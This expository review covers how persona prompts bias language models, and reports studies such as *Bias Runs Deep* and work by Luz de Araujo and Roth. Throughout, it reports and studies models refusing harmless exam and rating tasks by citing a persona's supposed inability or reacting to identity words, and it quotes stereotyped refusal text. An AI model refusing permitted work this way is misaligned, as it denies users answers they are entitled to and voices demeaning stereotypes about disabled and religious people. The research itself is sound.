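# Bias from persona assignment in language models: refusals, faulty assumptions and unprompted stereotypes in task answers

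## Persona prompts and how their effects on answers are measured

A persona prompt tells a large language model what kind of person to answer as, or what kind of person is asking. People write such prompts to change a model's tone, opinions or choice of examples, but the prompts can also change whether the model answers a factual question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a model which boat builder invented the hovercraft in 1956 and got the right name, Christopher Cockerell. When they put a short description of the user as a professional swimmer from Colombia before the same question, the model apologized, wrote that the question did not seem related to the swimmer's background, and gave no name.

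Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that researchers increasingly treat the simulated answers as evidence about human behavior. Game developers use persona prompts to create characters. An assistant that keeps a memory of its user also carries a kind of persona into each new conversation, even when the user only wants help with a spreadsheet.

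One of three failures that recur across the studies is the false refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request it could have answered. The refusal is an abstention if the model gives the persona's supposed lack of ability or knowledge as the reason. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) collected many abstentions from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, such as "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations."

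A faulty premise is a false assumption, drawn from the persona, that the model uses in its reasoning. The same ChatGPT, playing an atheist, was apparently asked about the absolute poverty line, an ordinary term in sociology. It replied that it did not believe in such a line "drawn by any higher power or divine authority" and gave no answer. A faulty premise can also lead the model to choose a wrong answer confidently.

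Unprompted stereotyped context is detail about the persona's group that the model adds although neither the question nor the answer needs it. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026; a different Gupta) gave models programming puzzles in English with a note on the developer's nationality, gender and experience. The replies included greetings such as "Olá" and "Namaste".

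### Three ways a persona reaches a model

Most chat models take a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt sets general instructions for the whole conversation and usually comes from whoever configured the model. The user prompt contains the task. Researchers often put the persona in the system prompt and the test question in the user prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) did this for the models that accept a system prompt. For the others, they put the persona sentence at the top of the user prompt.

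Persona assignment means instructing a model to answer as a given kind of person. Luz de Araujo and Roth used only a short sentence naming the persona, such as "You are a woman." *Bias Runs Deep* used longer instructions, one of which adds that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." To follow that instruction, a model has to decide what a religious person or a disabled person knows and can do, because the prompt doesn't specify it. *Bias Runs Deep* selected its three instructions from ten candidates by assigning a composite identity (18 years old, physically disabled, Jewish, blonde, African-American and queer) and checking that the model could then state attributes such as its age, religion and hair color. This check confirms that the model retains the persona, but it doesn't test whether the wording also encourages guesses about ability.

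A researcher can also ask about a persona without assigning it, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman" or "Would a Black person label this text as offensive?" The model then predicts how someone else would respond. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 earlier papers and found direct assignment, this third-person form, and an interview form. In the interview form, the persona states their race or gender in a short transcript, and the model continues as the interviewee.

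Finally, a persona can describe the user instead of giving the model a role to play. The Colombian swimmer is a user persona, and so is the line in the programming study that begins "You are assisting a developer with this background." Models sometimes confuse the two kinds. When Akpinar and colleagues described the user as an orthodontist and asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge (the Danube), the model replied that it was itself an orthodontist and that its knowledge was mostly about dentistry. They found this confusion in 35 of 2,000 cases that they had picked because the persona changed whether the answer was correct.

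Different persona formats are likely to produce different results. A model can write "As a disabled person, I cannot do this" only when it speaks as the persona. In the third-person format, the same stereotype would appear as a low prediction about someone else, and with a user persona it might appear as a simplified answer or a suggestion to ask an expert. Studies have found that format matters, though much of the evidence comes from tasks other than factual questions. Across five open models, Lutz and colleagues got fewer stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of real people, when they used the interview form or signaled the group through a name such as "Ms. Garcia."

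Even within one format the wording can reverse a finding. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of letting a model know who its user is. One of their examples is a health question that the model Gemma-3-27B answers with "yes" when it knows nothing about the user:

| How the model learns the user's gender | Who gets a "yes" |
|---|---|
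| "The user is ..." | only the non-binary user |
| "I am ..." | nobody |
| A name | only the man |
| Earlier chat history | everyone |

On one question, a researcher who tested only names would report that the model favors men, but would report no gap if they used chat histories instead. Over the whole experiment, the six cues gave strongly correlated answers, but the differences between groups still shifted enough from cue to cue that Weeber and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from any one cue.

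Before the main experiment in the programming study, Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of describing the developer and looked for traces of the description in the output. A neutral line of context left few traces, whether it came before or after the task. A first-person introduction left more, and the "You are assisting a developer" wording left the most, so they chose that one. This is defensible if the aim is to study an effect that might otherwise stay hidden. But their rates come from the most sensitive of the five prompts, and a subtler memory feature in a real product could well produce lower ones.

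Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between wordings most directly. They measured an attribute's effect on a question with two options, A and B, as the difference in the model's log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), between two personas that differ only in that attribute. They then used patterns found under one prompt to predict effects under another. After a rewording that included a change in the perspective from which the model answers, patterns estimated afresh predicted better than patterns carried over from the old prompt in all six models compared. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often made predictions only slightly worse. The questions concern opinions and decisions, which have no answer key, and the models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so this is indirect evidence about accuracy on factual tasks.

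### How a benchmark turns replies into a score

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. For multiple-choice questions, researchers tell the model to end its reply with a fixed phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer is ...", and a program extracts the letter from that phrase and compares it with the key. For coding tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. For free-form answers, researchers may compare the text with a list of accepted answers or have a second language model grade it.

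A reply such as "As a religious person, I cannot answer this" contains no letter for the program to match, so it counts as an error, just as a wrong letter or an empty output would. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without a persona. With one, it refuses 20 questions and gets 56 of the other 80 right. Its score drops from 70% to 56%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered is still 70% (56 of 80). Another model might attempt all 100 questions with the persona and also get 56 right. Both models score 56%, but only the second reasoned worse or knew less on the questions it tried.

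Some studies score differently. Weeber and colleagues leave out invalid replies, which were about 1% of their total. In the programming study, GPT-OSS-120B so often reached its length limit mid-reasoning that the researchers dropped 3,928 empty outputs out of 20,045. Three quarters of those came from hard problems, so the remaining questions were easier on average than the full benchmark.

Papers also use different rules to count refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) count any reply that starts with "I'm sorry," "as an AI," "I cannot" or a similar phrase. Luz de Araujo and Roth search the entire reply for such phrases, but record a refusal only if their program could not extract an answer, because models sometimes hedge and then answer anyway. A reply that begins "I'm sorry" and ends "the answer is C" is a refusal under the first rule but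 an ordinary answer under the second, and this difference is enough to make refusal rates from different papers hard to compare.

Unprompted stereotyped context doesn't affect a benchmark score. Code that passes every test is correct even if the reply opens with "Namaste," so a person, or a second model with clear instructions, has to check the replies for such context.

### What the baselines isolate

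Measuring a persona's effect requires a baseline, which is the model's score on the same questions with no persona or a neutral one. The simplest baseline leaves out the persona sentence. The difference in scores then combines the effects of the extra words, the instruction to play a role and the identity itself.

Using "a human" as the persona in the same instruction separates the effect of role-play from the effect of the identity. A gap between "a human" and "a religious person" then comes from the identity, apart from small effects of wording. In *Bias Runs Deep*, "a human" and no persona gave statistically indistinguishable scores on the main model, which suggests that role-play alone did not lower scores there. *Bias Runs Deep* also tested "an average human" to see whether the model would treat some groups as less able than average, and compared pairs that differ in only one attribute,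 such as an able-bodied and a physically-disabled person.

The wording of a persona prompt can also affect answers by chance. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth used control personas consisting of "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4, such as "fruitful facilitator" and "dependable underling." These all name roughly the same role, so differences in answers between them should come from phrasing. On every model and dataset, scores varied more across the 162 ordinary personas than across the controls, which mostly stayed near the no-persona score. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart.

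I'd be a little careful with that number.

Even if wording is the only cause, the gap between best and worst will tend to be larger among 162 personas than among 30, so it is fairer to compare the overall spread. The word "underling" is also not quite neutral.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, approach the same problem with attributes that plainly have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or "Your favorite color is green." For each of these personas p they take the accuracy M(p, T) on a task T, subtract the accuracy without a persona, M(∅, T), and report the lowest result:

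Robustness = min over p of [M(p, T) − M(∅, T)]

A value of zero means that even the worst irrelevant detail did no harm. The lowest of a dozen noisy scores will usually fall a bit below zero by chance, so a significance test is also used. Some irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, though no familiar stereotype links a detail such as liking green to skill at algebra. A drop under a disability persona is therefore not enough to show that a stereotype caused it. To show that, either the replies must contain the stereotype or the drop must be clearly larger than the drops from irrelevant details.

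Several of these studies use McNemar's test because the model answers the same questions with and without the persona. The test ignores questions the model got right both times or wrong both times, and checks whether changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right by more than chance would explain.

### When a lower score is what the user asked for

When a model answering as a young child fails a calculus problem, the failure fits the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore separate attributes that should affect performance, such as education and expertise, from task-irrelevant attributes, which have no bearing on the correct answer. Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on the question. Being religious may matter for a question about one's own beliefs, but not for one about the entropy of boiling water. *Bias Runs Deep* takes the position that none of its 19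 identities justifies a lower score on any of its 24 datasets.

A group's average test result does not limit what a member can know, and the persona sentence gives no information about the individual's schooling. This weakens the objection that a faithful simulation should reproduce the real differences in average results between groups. The objection also does little to explain refusals, since a religious person taking a four-option chemistry test will normally pick one, even as a guess.

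Personas with an intellectual disability are harder to classify because the disability, unlike a physical one, may be relevant to certain answers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the model HER-32B sometimes refused even to write a self-introduction for such a persona, citing a policy against stereotyped depictions of vulnerable groups. This is a false refusal but not an abstention, because the stated reason was the policy, not the persona's abilities.

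## Refusals that cite the persona's supposed inability

Most measurements of abstentions come from *Bias Runs Deep*, in which Gupta and colleagues tested four models from 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, but the results are still worth examining closely because later studies have rarely separated abstentions from other wrong answers.

The main experiment used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. Gupta and colleagues gave it 19 personas from five groups (disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation) and asked it about 4,200 questions from 24 datasets under each persona. Twenty-two of the datasets are exams from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school history to professional law. Of the other two, one contains questions about sports and the other contains short programming tasks.

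The model's answers varied slightly between runs, even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so Gupta and colleagues ran every combination three times under each of three persona instructions and averaged the nine results. They also told the model to show its work on the multiple-choice questions, which probably helps explain why so many of its refusals include a reason.

### The reasons in the replies

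When asked a law question as a physically-disabled person, the model wrote that it was "unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research." When asked a physics question as a religious person, it wrote, "I do not possess the expertise or knowledge in the field of physics." As a Donald Trump supporter, it wrote that it put loyalty to the president's policies ahead of scientific knowledge and was therefore "not well-versed in the topic of transition metals."

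Some of these excuses are more wrong than others. Choosing one of four options in a law exam takes no physical effort, so the law excuse makes no sense for anyone. In another reply, the model claimed that a physically disabled person could not read anything about the sociologist Durkheim, although the question itself was written. The physics and chemistry excuses could be true of some religious people and some Trump supporters.

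Some of the religious replies reject the question itself. In response to a chemistry problem about the vaporization of water, the model placed the answer in "the divine wisdom of our Creator" and gave no number. This reply is closer to a religious objection than to an admission of ignorance, and it overlaps with the faulty premise. Gupta and colleagues count such replies as abstentions, so their totals probably include some refusals based on belief rather than inability.

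When Gupta and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether a physically-disabled or an able-bodied person is better at math, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. But when assigned the persona of a physically-disabled person, it declined a math question because of the disability, even though it answered the same question correctly with an able-bodied persona.

Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety training had only a surface-level effect. They are right that the denial didn't predict how the model behaved under a persona. But a direct question about a stereotype is an easy test, since developers train models on similar questions, and the contrast doesn't establish that the model had a fixed underlying belief about disabled people. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the abstentions come from the original training text,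 later training on human feedback, or hard-coded processing of the output.

The refusal "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to ..." closely resembles a stock refusal of the period, "As an AI language model, I am unable to ...", with the persona in place of the AI. The persona sentence may have triggered a refusal pattern that the model had learned for other purposes. That can't be the whole explanation, because "As an able-bodied person" fits the template equally well and the able-bodied persona lost very little accuracy.

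### How much accuracy ChatGPT-3.5 lost

Accuracy for the physically-disabled and religious personas was at least 35% lower, in relative terms, than for "a human." A fall from 60 correct answers to 39, for example, would be a 35% drop. Only the man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall.

| Persona | Datasets with a significant drop (of 24) | Abstentions as a share of errors |
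|---|---|---|
| Physically-disabled person | 23 | 58% |
| Religious person | 21 | 49% |
| Atheist | 20 | 35% |
| Trump supporter | 12 | under 11% |
| African person | 4 | under 11% |
| Woman | 0 | under 11% |

The right-hand column gives abstentions as a share of errors, so their share of all questions is smaller. If a persona gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and 58% of those errors are abstentions, the model has abstained on about 35 questions. That is still a large number for an exam that the model could attempt when assigned the persona "a human."

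The table also shows that the quoted refusals are not typical of the personas' errors. Abstentions made up less than 11% of errors for every political, racial and gender persona, including the Trump supporter, which refused to discuss transition metals. That persona still lost accuracy on half the datasets, and most of its errors must have come from something other than abstention. Gupta and colleagues also found differences between pairs of personas on questions that the model answered under both.

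Some of the drops follow familiar stereotypes. The religious persona scored 45% lower than the atheist persona in computer science and 33% lower in the natural sciences, with no significant difference in mathematics. But the atheist persona also scored well below "a human," so the gap does not simply reflect an association between atheism and scientific talent.

The pattern for the disabled persona is harder to connect to any particular stereotype. That persona scored below the able-bodied persona in all five subject areas, from 23% lower in ethics to 48% lower in mathematics. The largest drop on a single dataset was 62.5%, in high-school world history. Many questions in that exam quote a historical document. Judging by the Durkheim reply, the score may have dropped because the model sometimes treated physical disability as an inability to read, but Gupta and colleagues don't test this.

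### The other three models

Gupta and colleagues gave 12 of the personas to three more models: the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B (an open model from Meta) and GPT-4-Turbo. They ran each combination once, with a single persona instruction. For every group, they then looked for the pair of personas with the most significant differences, such as able-bodied against physically-disabled, and counted the datasets on which the two differed:

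| Model | Disability | Religion | Race | Gender | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, June 2023 | 23 | 19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, November 2023 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3 | 10 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The November version of ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the June version. All 12 personas scored significantly below "a human," and racial and gender personas that had made little difference in June made a difference on almost every dataset. This suggests that a model update can make the problem much worse within five months. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the June figures average over three instructions and the November figures come from one.

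In the November model, some comparisons between personas reached a drop of 100%, meaning that one persona got nothing right on a dataset. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option exam, so a zero there would almost have to come from replies without a usable answer letter, such as refusals. On the programming tasks, a zero could instead come from broken code. Gupta and colleagues give abstention shares only for the June model.

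Llama-2 showed a different pattern. Ten of its 12 personas scored significantly lower than "a human," but the gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was small, while the gaps by race and gender were large. One would expect the models to agree more if they had all absorbed the same stereotypes from similar text.

GPT-4-Turbo showed by far the smallest effects. Five of its 12 personas differed significantly from "a human" across all questions combined: the physically disabled person, the religious person, the atheist, and the supporters of Trump and of Barack Obama. The results for individual datasets are weaker evidence, because with 24 comparisons at the 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance. The counts of 1 and 2 in the bottom row are therefore close to what chance would produce. The 6 for religion is probably not due to chance, although it comes from the most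 divergent of several pairs.

### Prompts that were meant to stop the abstentions

Since many of the errors were open refusals, the obvious remedy is to tell the model not to refuse. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the June ChatGPT-3.5, together with instructions against stereotyping and instructions to treat the persona as equal to anyone else. They added each sentence to the same persona instruction and measured how far the physically-disabled persona scored below the able-bodied one on four exams:

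| Addition to the persona prompt | World history | Law | College math | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 26.1% |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 65.2% | 49.6% | 33.7% | 41.7% |
| "Refusing to provide an answer is not acceptable" | 41.9% | 32.3% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| No "stereotypical assumptions about this role" | 64.1% | 35.4% | 5.9% | 32.9% |
| "abilities equal to those of any human" | 36.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 14.2% |
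| A profession, such as "historian" | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% |

For the disabled persona, the blunt request not to refuse cut the average drop over the four exams from 44% to 26%, and the sentence about equal abilities cut it to 25%. The polite request did not help. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the general instructions had little or no effect is therefore slightly too harsh for this persona, though the remaining drop is still far too large for anyone who wants correct answers.

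Their conclusion is better supported for the religious persona. On four science and computing exams, it scored 53% below the atheist persona on average, and the sentence about equal abilities did not change that gap. A warning against stereotypes reduced it to about 40%.

The conference version of the paper makes the general instructions look worse than they were. In it, Gupta and colleagues present one wording, a persona "who is an expert in the subject," as the best of the eleven they tried. For the disabled persona, this wording was one of the worst, with an average drop of about 50%, a larger drop than with no added wording. It worked best for the religious persona, which may be why they chose it.

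A single cell of the table is also weak evidence. The college math exam, for example, has only 99 questions. If the able-bodied persona gets 40 right, a change of four in the disabled persona's correct answers moves the figure by ten percentage points.

Naming a profession worked much better than anything else. Gupta and colleagues matched the profession to the exam, changing "a physically-disabled person" to "a physically-disabled historian" for history and "a physically-disabled lawyer" for law, and made the same change to the able-bodied persona. The average drop shrank to 6%, and for the religious persona it shrank to between 1% and 2%. ChatGPT-3.5 could evidently answer questions it had refused as beyond the persona's ability, and it did so once the prompt described someone who would plausibly know the answers.

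This remedy has limited use. Whoever writes the prompt has to know the subject in advance, and in a real conversation the subject can change from one message to the next. The remedy also avoids the stereotype without correcting it, because the prompt now describes a different person. A user who wants a disabled character with no particular profession still can't get one who reliably answers history questions.

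### Whether the model was only following instructions

One of the three persona instructions says that responses should mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities." A model that follows this closely might reasonably abstain, in which case the abstentions would result from the prompt and reveal little about the model. The other two instructions are softer, but one still requires answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity," and the other requires the model to stay true to the role's "characteristics and attributes."

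The wording about abilities can't be the main cause. The three additional models received only the instruction about the nature of the identity, which doesn't mention knowledge or ability. In one of them, the November ChatGPT-3.5, all 12 personas still scored below "a human". The repair experiments used the instruction about characteristics and attributes, and before any repair the disabled persona scored 71% below the able-bodied one in world history.

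More importantly, obedience doesn't explain the direction of the effect. The able-bodied persona came with the same instructions but scored significantly below "a human" on only 2 of 24 datasets. The prompt doesn't specify what either persona can do, so the lower estimate of the disabled persona's ability came from the model.

The results of the repair prompts support this reply. The sentence about equal abilities supplies the missing fact, so a model that follows its prompt should have closed the gap. ChatGPT-3.5 closed less than half of the gap for the disabled persona and none of it for the religious one.

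Gupta and colleagues also found, oddly, that a persona both physically disabled and religious scored higher than either the disabled or the religious persona alone. A careful simulator that treated both traits as limits on a person's knowledge would hardly raise its estimate of that knowledge for someone with both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that on some questions only one of the traits leads to biased reasoning, and the other weakens that bias. This explanation fits the data, but they offer it only as a guess.

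The objection has some merit, because emphasizing the role clearly made matters worse. With one of the three instructions, which the paper doesn't identify, the average drop for the disabled persona rose from 40% to 53%. The effect was even stronger in the repair experiments. When Gupta and colleagues told the model to make every effort to answer "while staying within the scope of this role," the religious persona's average deficit against the atheist persona rose from 53% to 83%. They meant to encourage the model, but it seems to have responded mainly to the part about scope.

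All three instructions tell the model to stay faithful to the persona, and the study has no results for the bare sentence "You are a religious person." In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used that kind of sentence with 1,800 MMLU questions and told the models to reply with only the letter of the answer. They ran 720 tests across four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to compare personas by sex, ethnicity and migrant status. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. At a 5% threshold, chance alone could have produced more than five.

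The two studies differ in too many ways to establish that the demanding instructions were to blame. Sorokovikova and colleagues used newer models and left them almost no room to write a sentence beginning "As a ...". They also had no disability or religion personas, the groups in which ChatGPT-3.5 abstained most. Its race and gender personas had produced few abstentions even under the strict instructions. The fairest conclusion is that an insistent role instruction increases abstentions, and that the model's own assumptions determine which personas are affected.

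### Abstentions in a study of cultural norms

In *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reused the same three persona instructions on a different task. The model read a short story or a statement about etiquette and judged whether the behavior was acceptable in a given country or region. The correct answer depends on the place, so the persona should make no difference. They tested 36 personas on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral 7B.

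Some refusals were recognizable as abstentions. One began, "As a transgender man, I don't have personal opinions or knowledge about ..." In another, the model claimed not to know about "fancy stuff like traditions," which reads like a caricature of an uneducated speaker.

Gemma 2 refused most often. On the etiquette statements, it refused 53 times as a transgender man, 42 times as a transgender woman, 42 times as a Black person and 29 times as a physically disabled person, compared with 24 times as a White person. GPT-4o-mini did not refuse under any persona.

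These counts include more than one kind of refusal. For the Black, White and dark-skinned personas, models often declined because the request relied on "harmful stereotypes about race and cultural understanding," a reason that concerns the prompt rather than the persona's abilities. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot," which does not distinguish these refusals from those that cite the persona's inability.

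Refusals were also rare. In the published counts for the story dataset, no persona had more than 11 refusals in any model, which is less than half a percent of the roughly 2,600 stories. By contrast, ChatGPT-3.5 abstained on a large part of its exams when it answered as a disabled person. Part of the difference may come from the task prompt, in which the models were told to answer "yes," "no" or "neutral" and to omit explanations.

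A model that never refuses can still lose accuracy. On the stories, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 56.3% with an able-bodied persona to 50.7% with a physically-disabled persona, a drop that counting only refusals would miss.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared the three instructions. Averaged over all personas, accuracy barely changed with the wording for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2, but it varied more for Mistral. For Llama 3, accuracy on the etiquette statements was different under the instruction about knowledge and abilities than under the other two. These averages could hide a larger effect on particular personas, but nothing in them suggests that one badly chosen instruction produced the differences.

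### Evidence from newer models

The closest later test of a disability persona on exam-style questions is the benchmark in Yin and Huang's *DIF* (2025). They modeled their prompt on the one in *Bias Runs Deep* and told the model that it was, for example, a "Physically disabled American assistant" whose responses should "closely embody your identity." Eight open models answered 1,000 grade-school math problems in multiple-choice form.

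Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the eight, got 302 right with no group named, 290 as an able-bodied persona and 165 as a physically disabled one. The disability persona made almost no difference in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with scores of 601 against 602 in one and 597 against 597 in the other. Most of the mid-sized models showed no drop, but Mistral 7B fell from 258 to 218.

The score of 165 is also suspicious because guessing among the four options on each problem would get about 250 right. The model probably failed to give a usable answer on many problems, either by refusing or by replying in the wrong format. Yin and Huang don't count these cases separately, so their result is consistent with refusals but doesn't demonstrate them.

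The small model's results with other personas make it even less likely that it was simply following stereotypes. It got 210 right as an Asian American and 214 as a Jewish American, although both groups are commonly stereotyped as good at mathematics. Yin and Huang also replaced the groups with random strings of characters. In the small Llama, real groups disturbed the scores significantly more than random strings did, so the meaning of the words had some effect, though not one that closely matched common stereotypes.

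A low rate of valid answers is weak evidence of abstention in other settings too. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) poses moral dilemmas to models with assigned personas. Llama 2 gave a valid answer 93% of the time with no persona, 11% as a man and 7% as a conservative. The study counts a reply as invalid if the model refuses or fails to choose an option, and gives no sign that the model cited the persona's supposed inability. GPT-3.5, the model family with the worst abstentions in 2023, gave valid answers nearly every time as a conservative.

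Models from 2025 and 2026 seem to refuse less in general. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never declined a direct question that mentioned someone's identity. But that study assigned no personas, so it can't show whether a model would still refuse by claiming that its persona is unable to answer.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned identities to eight models and gave them a questionnaire about worldviews. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an identity, that of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It declined in all 173 recorded attempts on the grounds that tax evasion is illegal, but completed the questionnaire under the other three identities. The refusal concerned the persona's conduct, and because the questionnaire had no correct answers, models had little reason to claim that a persona lacked the knowledge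 to respond.

Abstentions have probably almost disappeared, but this has not been well tested. None of these newer studies tests a 2026 model with the combination that did the most damage in 2023: a disabled or religious persona, a strict instruction to stay in the role, and an exam question with room to explain. In 2025, Akpinar and colleagues still found models claiming ignorance in 868 of the 2,000 cases they examined, though the personas in that study described the user.

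## Refusals set off by identity words and sensitive tasks

Models also refuse under a persona without mentioning what the persona knows or can do. Luz de Araujo and Roth found replies such as "I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence," which cites the model's own inability and would rule out every human persona equally. In other replies, the model wrote that it couldn't give personal opinions, or it apologized without giving a reason.

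The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and five open models, all released by early 2024. The tasks included exam questions, questionnaires on social attitudes, and ratings of how offensive or racist a tweet is. Each prompt asked for a single letter or number, which made it easy to answer. Refusal rates still differed significantly between personas in all but one combination of model and dataset.

### One group under two names

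Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, refused 28.73% of the time when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.00% of the time when assigned "african-american person." The two terms overlap heavily in the United States, though they don't cover exactly the same people. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse with the first term as with the second, and three times as likely to refuse with "homosexual person" as with "gay person."

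If a model refused because of a belief about what Black people know, it should refuse with both terms. Refusals that occur mostly with one term look more like a reaction to the word itself.

The reasons given in refusals do not reliably explain why the model refused. GPT-4 refused questionnaire items 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, an Austrian far-right politician, with the explanation that it could not respond as him "or any other real person." Yet it refused only 22.82% of the time as the Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg, who was also a real person.

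Luz de Araujo and Roth also asked whether models refuse some groups more than others. They called a category of persona, such as race or profession, unequal if refusal rates varied more within it than among the control personas. Four of the 12 categories were unequal in GPT-4, and all 12 were in Mistral 7B. Race and sexuality were each unequal in six of the seven models.

This standard is easy to meet, because the control personas are near-synonyms while the professions range from surgeon to plumber, and any excess counts, however small. The averages for particular personas are more informative. Five of the seven models refused "black person" more than any other race persona, and its average refusal rate was 9.02%, against 4.31% for "white person," the next highest. Luz de Araujo and Roth consider it arguably desirable for a model to refuse to play a fascist, but the average for "person with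 fascism ideology" was only slightly higher than for "black person," at 10.53%.

### Refusals to judge a text on a group's behalf

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the largest experiment devoted to this kind of refusal, testing 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. They asked about each persona in the third person, as in "Would a White person classify the following text as ...?", and didn't assign it to the model.

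One of the three tasks is logical inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer is the same for everyone. The other two tasks are rating how polite and how offensive a text is, and people disagree about both. A model could reasonably object that Black people don't all find the same texts offensive. This makes a refusal easier to defend on the rating tasks than on a chemistry exam, although the model could still have given its best estimate.

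The prompt also had nine wordings, so testing each text with every persona and wording would take 135 prompts per text, or about 1.7 million for each model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates averages from random draws. They drew ten random pairs of persona and wording for each text, which reduced the total to about 127,000. Every persona appeared in more than 3,000 offensiveness prompts, so the average for each persona is fairly precise, but the estimates for a particular persona under a particular wording are based on much less data.

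On average, the models refused 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 1.37% of the inference prompts. The averages conceal very large differences between models, as this selection shows:

| Model | Logical inference | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.87% | 30.08% | 76.54% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56% | 35.69% | 87.36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06% | 1.59% | 23.45% |
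| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04% | 0.16% | 6.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.15% | 11.86% | 17.27% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 2.02% | 3.80% |

The two Llama 2 models account for about 70% of the average refusal rate for offensiveness and nearly all of the average for inference. Without them, the average offensiveness rate falls to about 5%. The median model refused only about 2% of the time.

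Refusals fell sharply in later Llama models. The Llama 3.2 models are much smaller than Llama 2, so the fairest comparison is between the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where the refusal rate on offensiveness prompts fell from 77% to 23% and then to 6%. Qwen's refusals also fell, but Gemma's rose. The first Gemma models almost never refused, while Gemma 2 9B refused about one in eight offensiveness prompts. A newer model therefore won't necessarily refuse less, and the developer's training choices probably matter more than the release date.

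### What forcing an answer did

The nine wordings combine three phrasings with three levels of strictness. The open wordings contain only the question. The next level adds "Only answer with the label," and the strictest also requires the model to pick one of the options.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues report that models tended to refuse more under the open wordings, and they give the offensiveness rates for five models. Together with the overall averages, those rates imply an approximate figure for the two stricter levels combined:

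| Model | Open wordings | Stricter wordings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 52% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | under 1% |

Demanding a label removed most of the refusals in three of the models, and nearly all of them in Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2. Both Llama 2 models refused more when the prompt insisted on an answer, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list them among the examples of the general trend.

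### Replies that only look like refusals

Some of the refusals counted under the open wordings may be answers. The study's refusal detector looks for certain openings in a response, including "no" followed by a comma or a period. Six of the nine wordings for the two rating tasks are yes-or-no questions. If the prompt is "Would a White person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?" and the model replies, "No, most White people would not find this offensive," the detector counts this answer as a refusal.

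The published regression results suggest that this may have happened often. Two of the three open wordings are yes-or-no questions, and they have the highest odds of refusal among all nine wordings. The third, which has the form "A White person would label this text as ...?", has about a fifth of the first open wording's odds of refusal, close to the odds for the strict wordings. If the models refused only because the open wordings allowed them to decline, the third should have produced about as many refusals as the other two.

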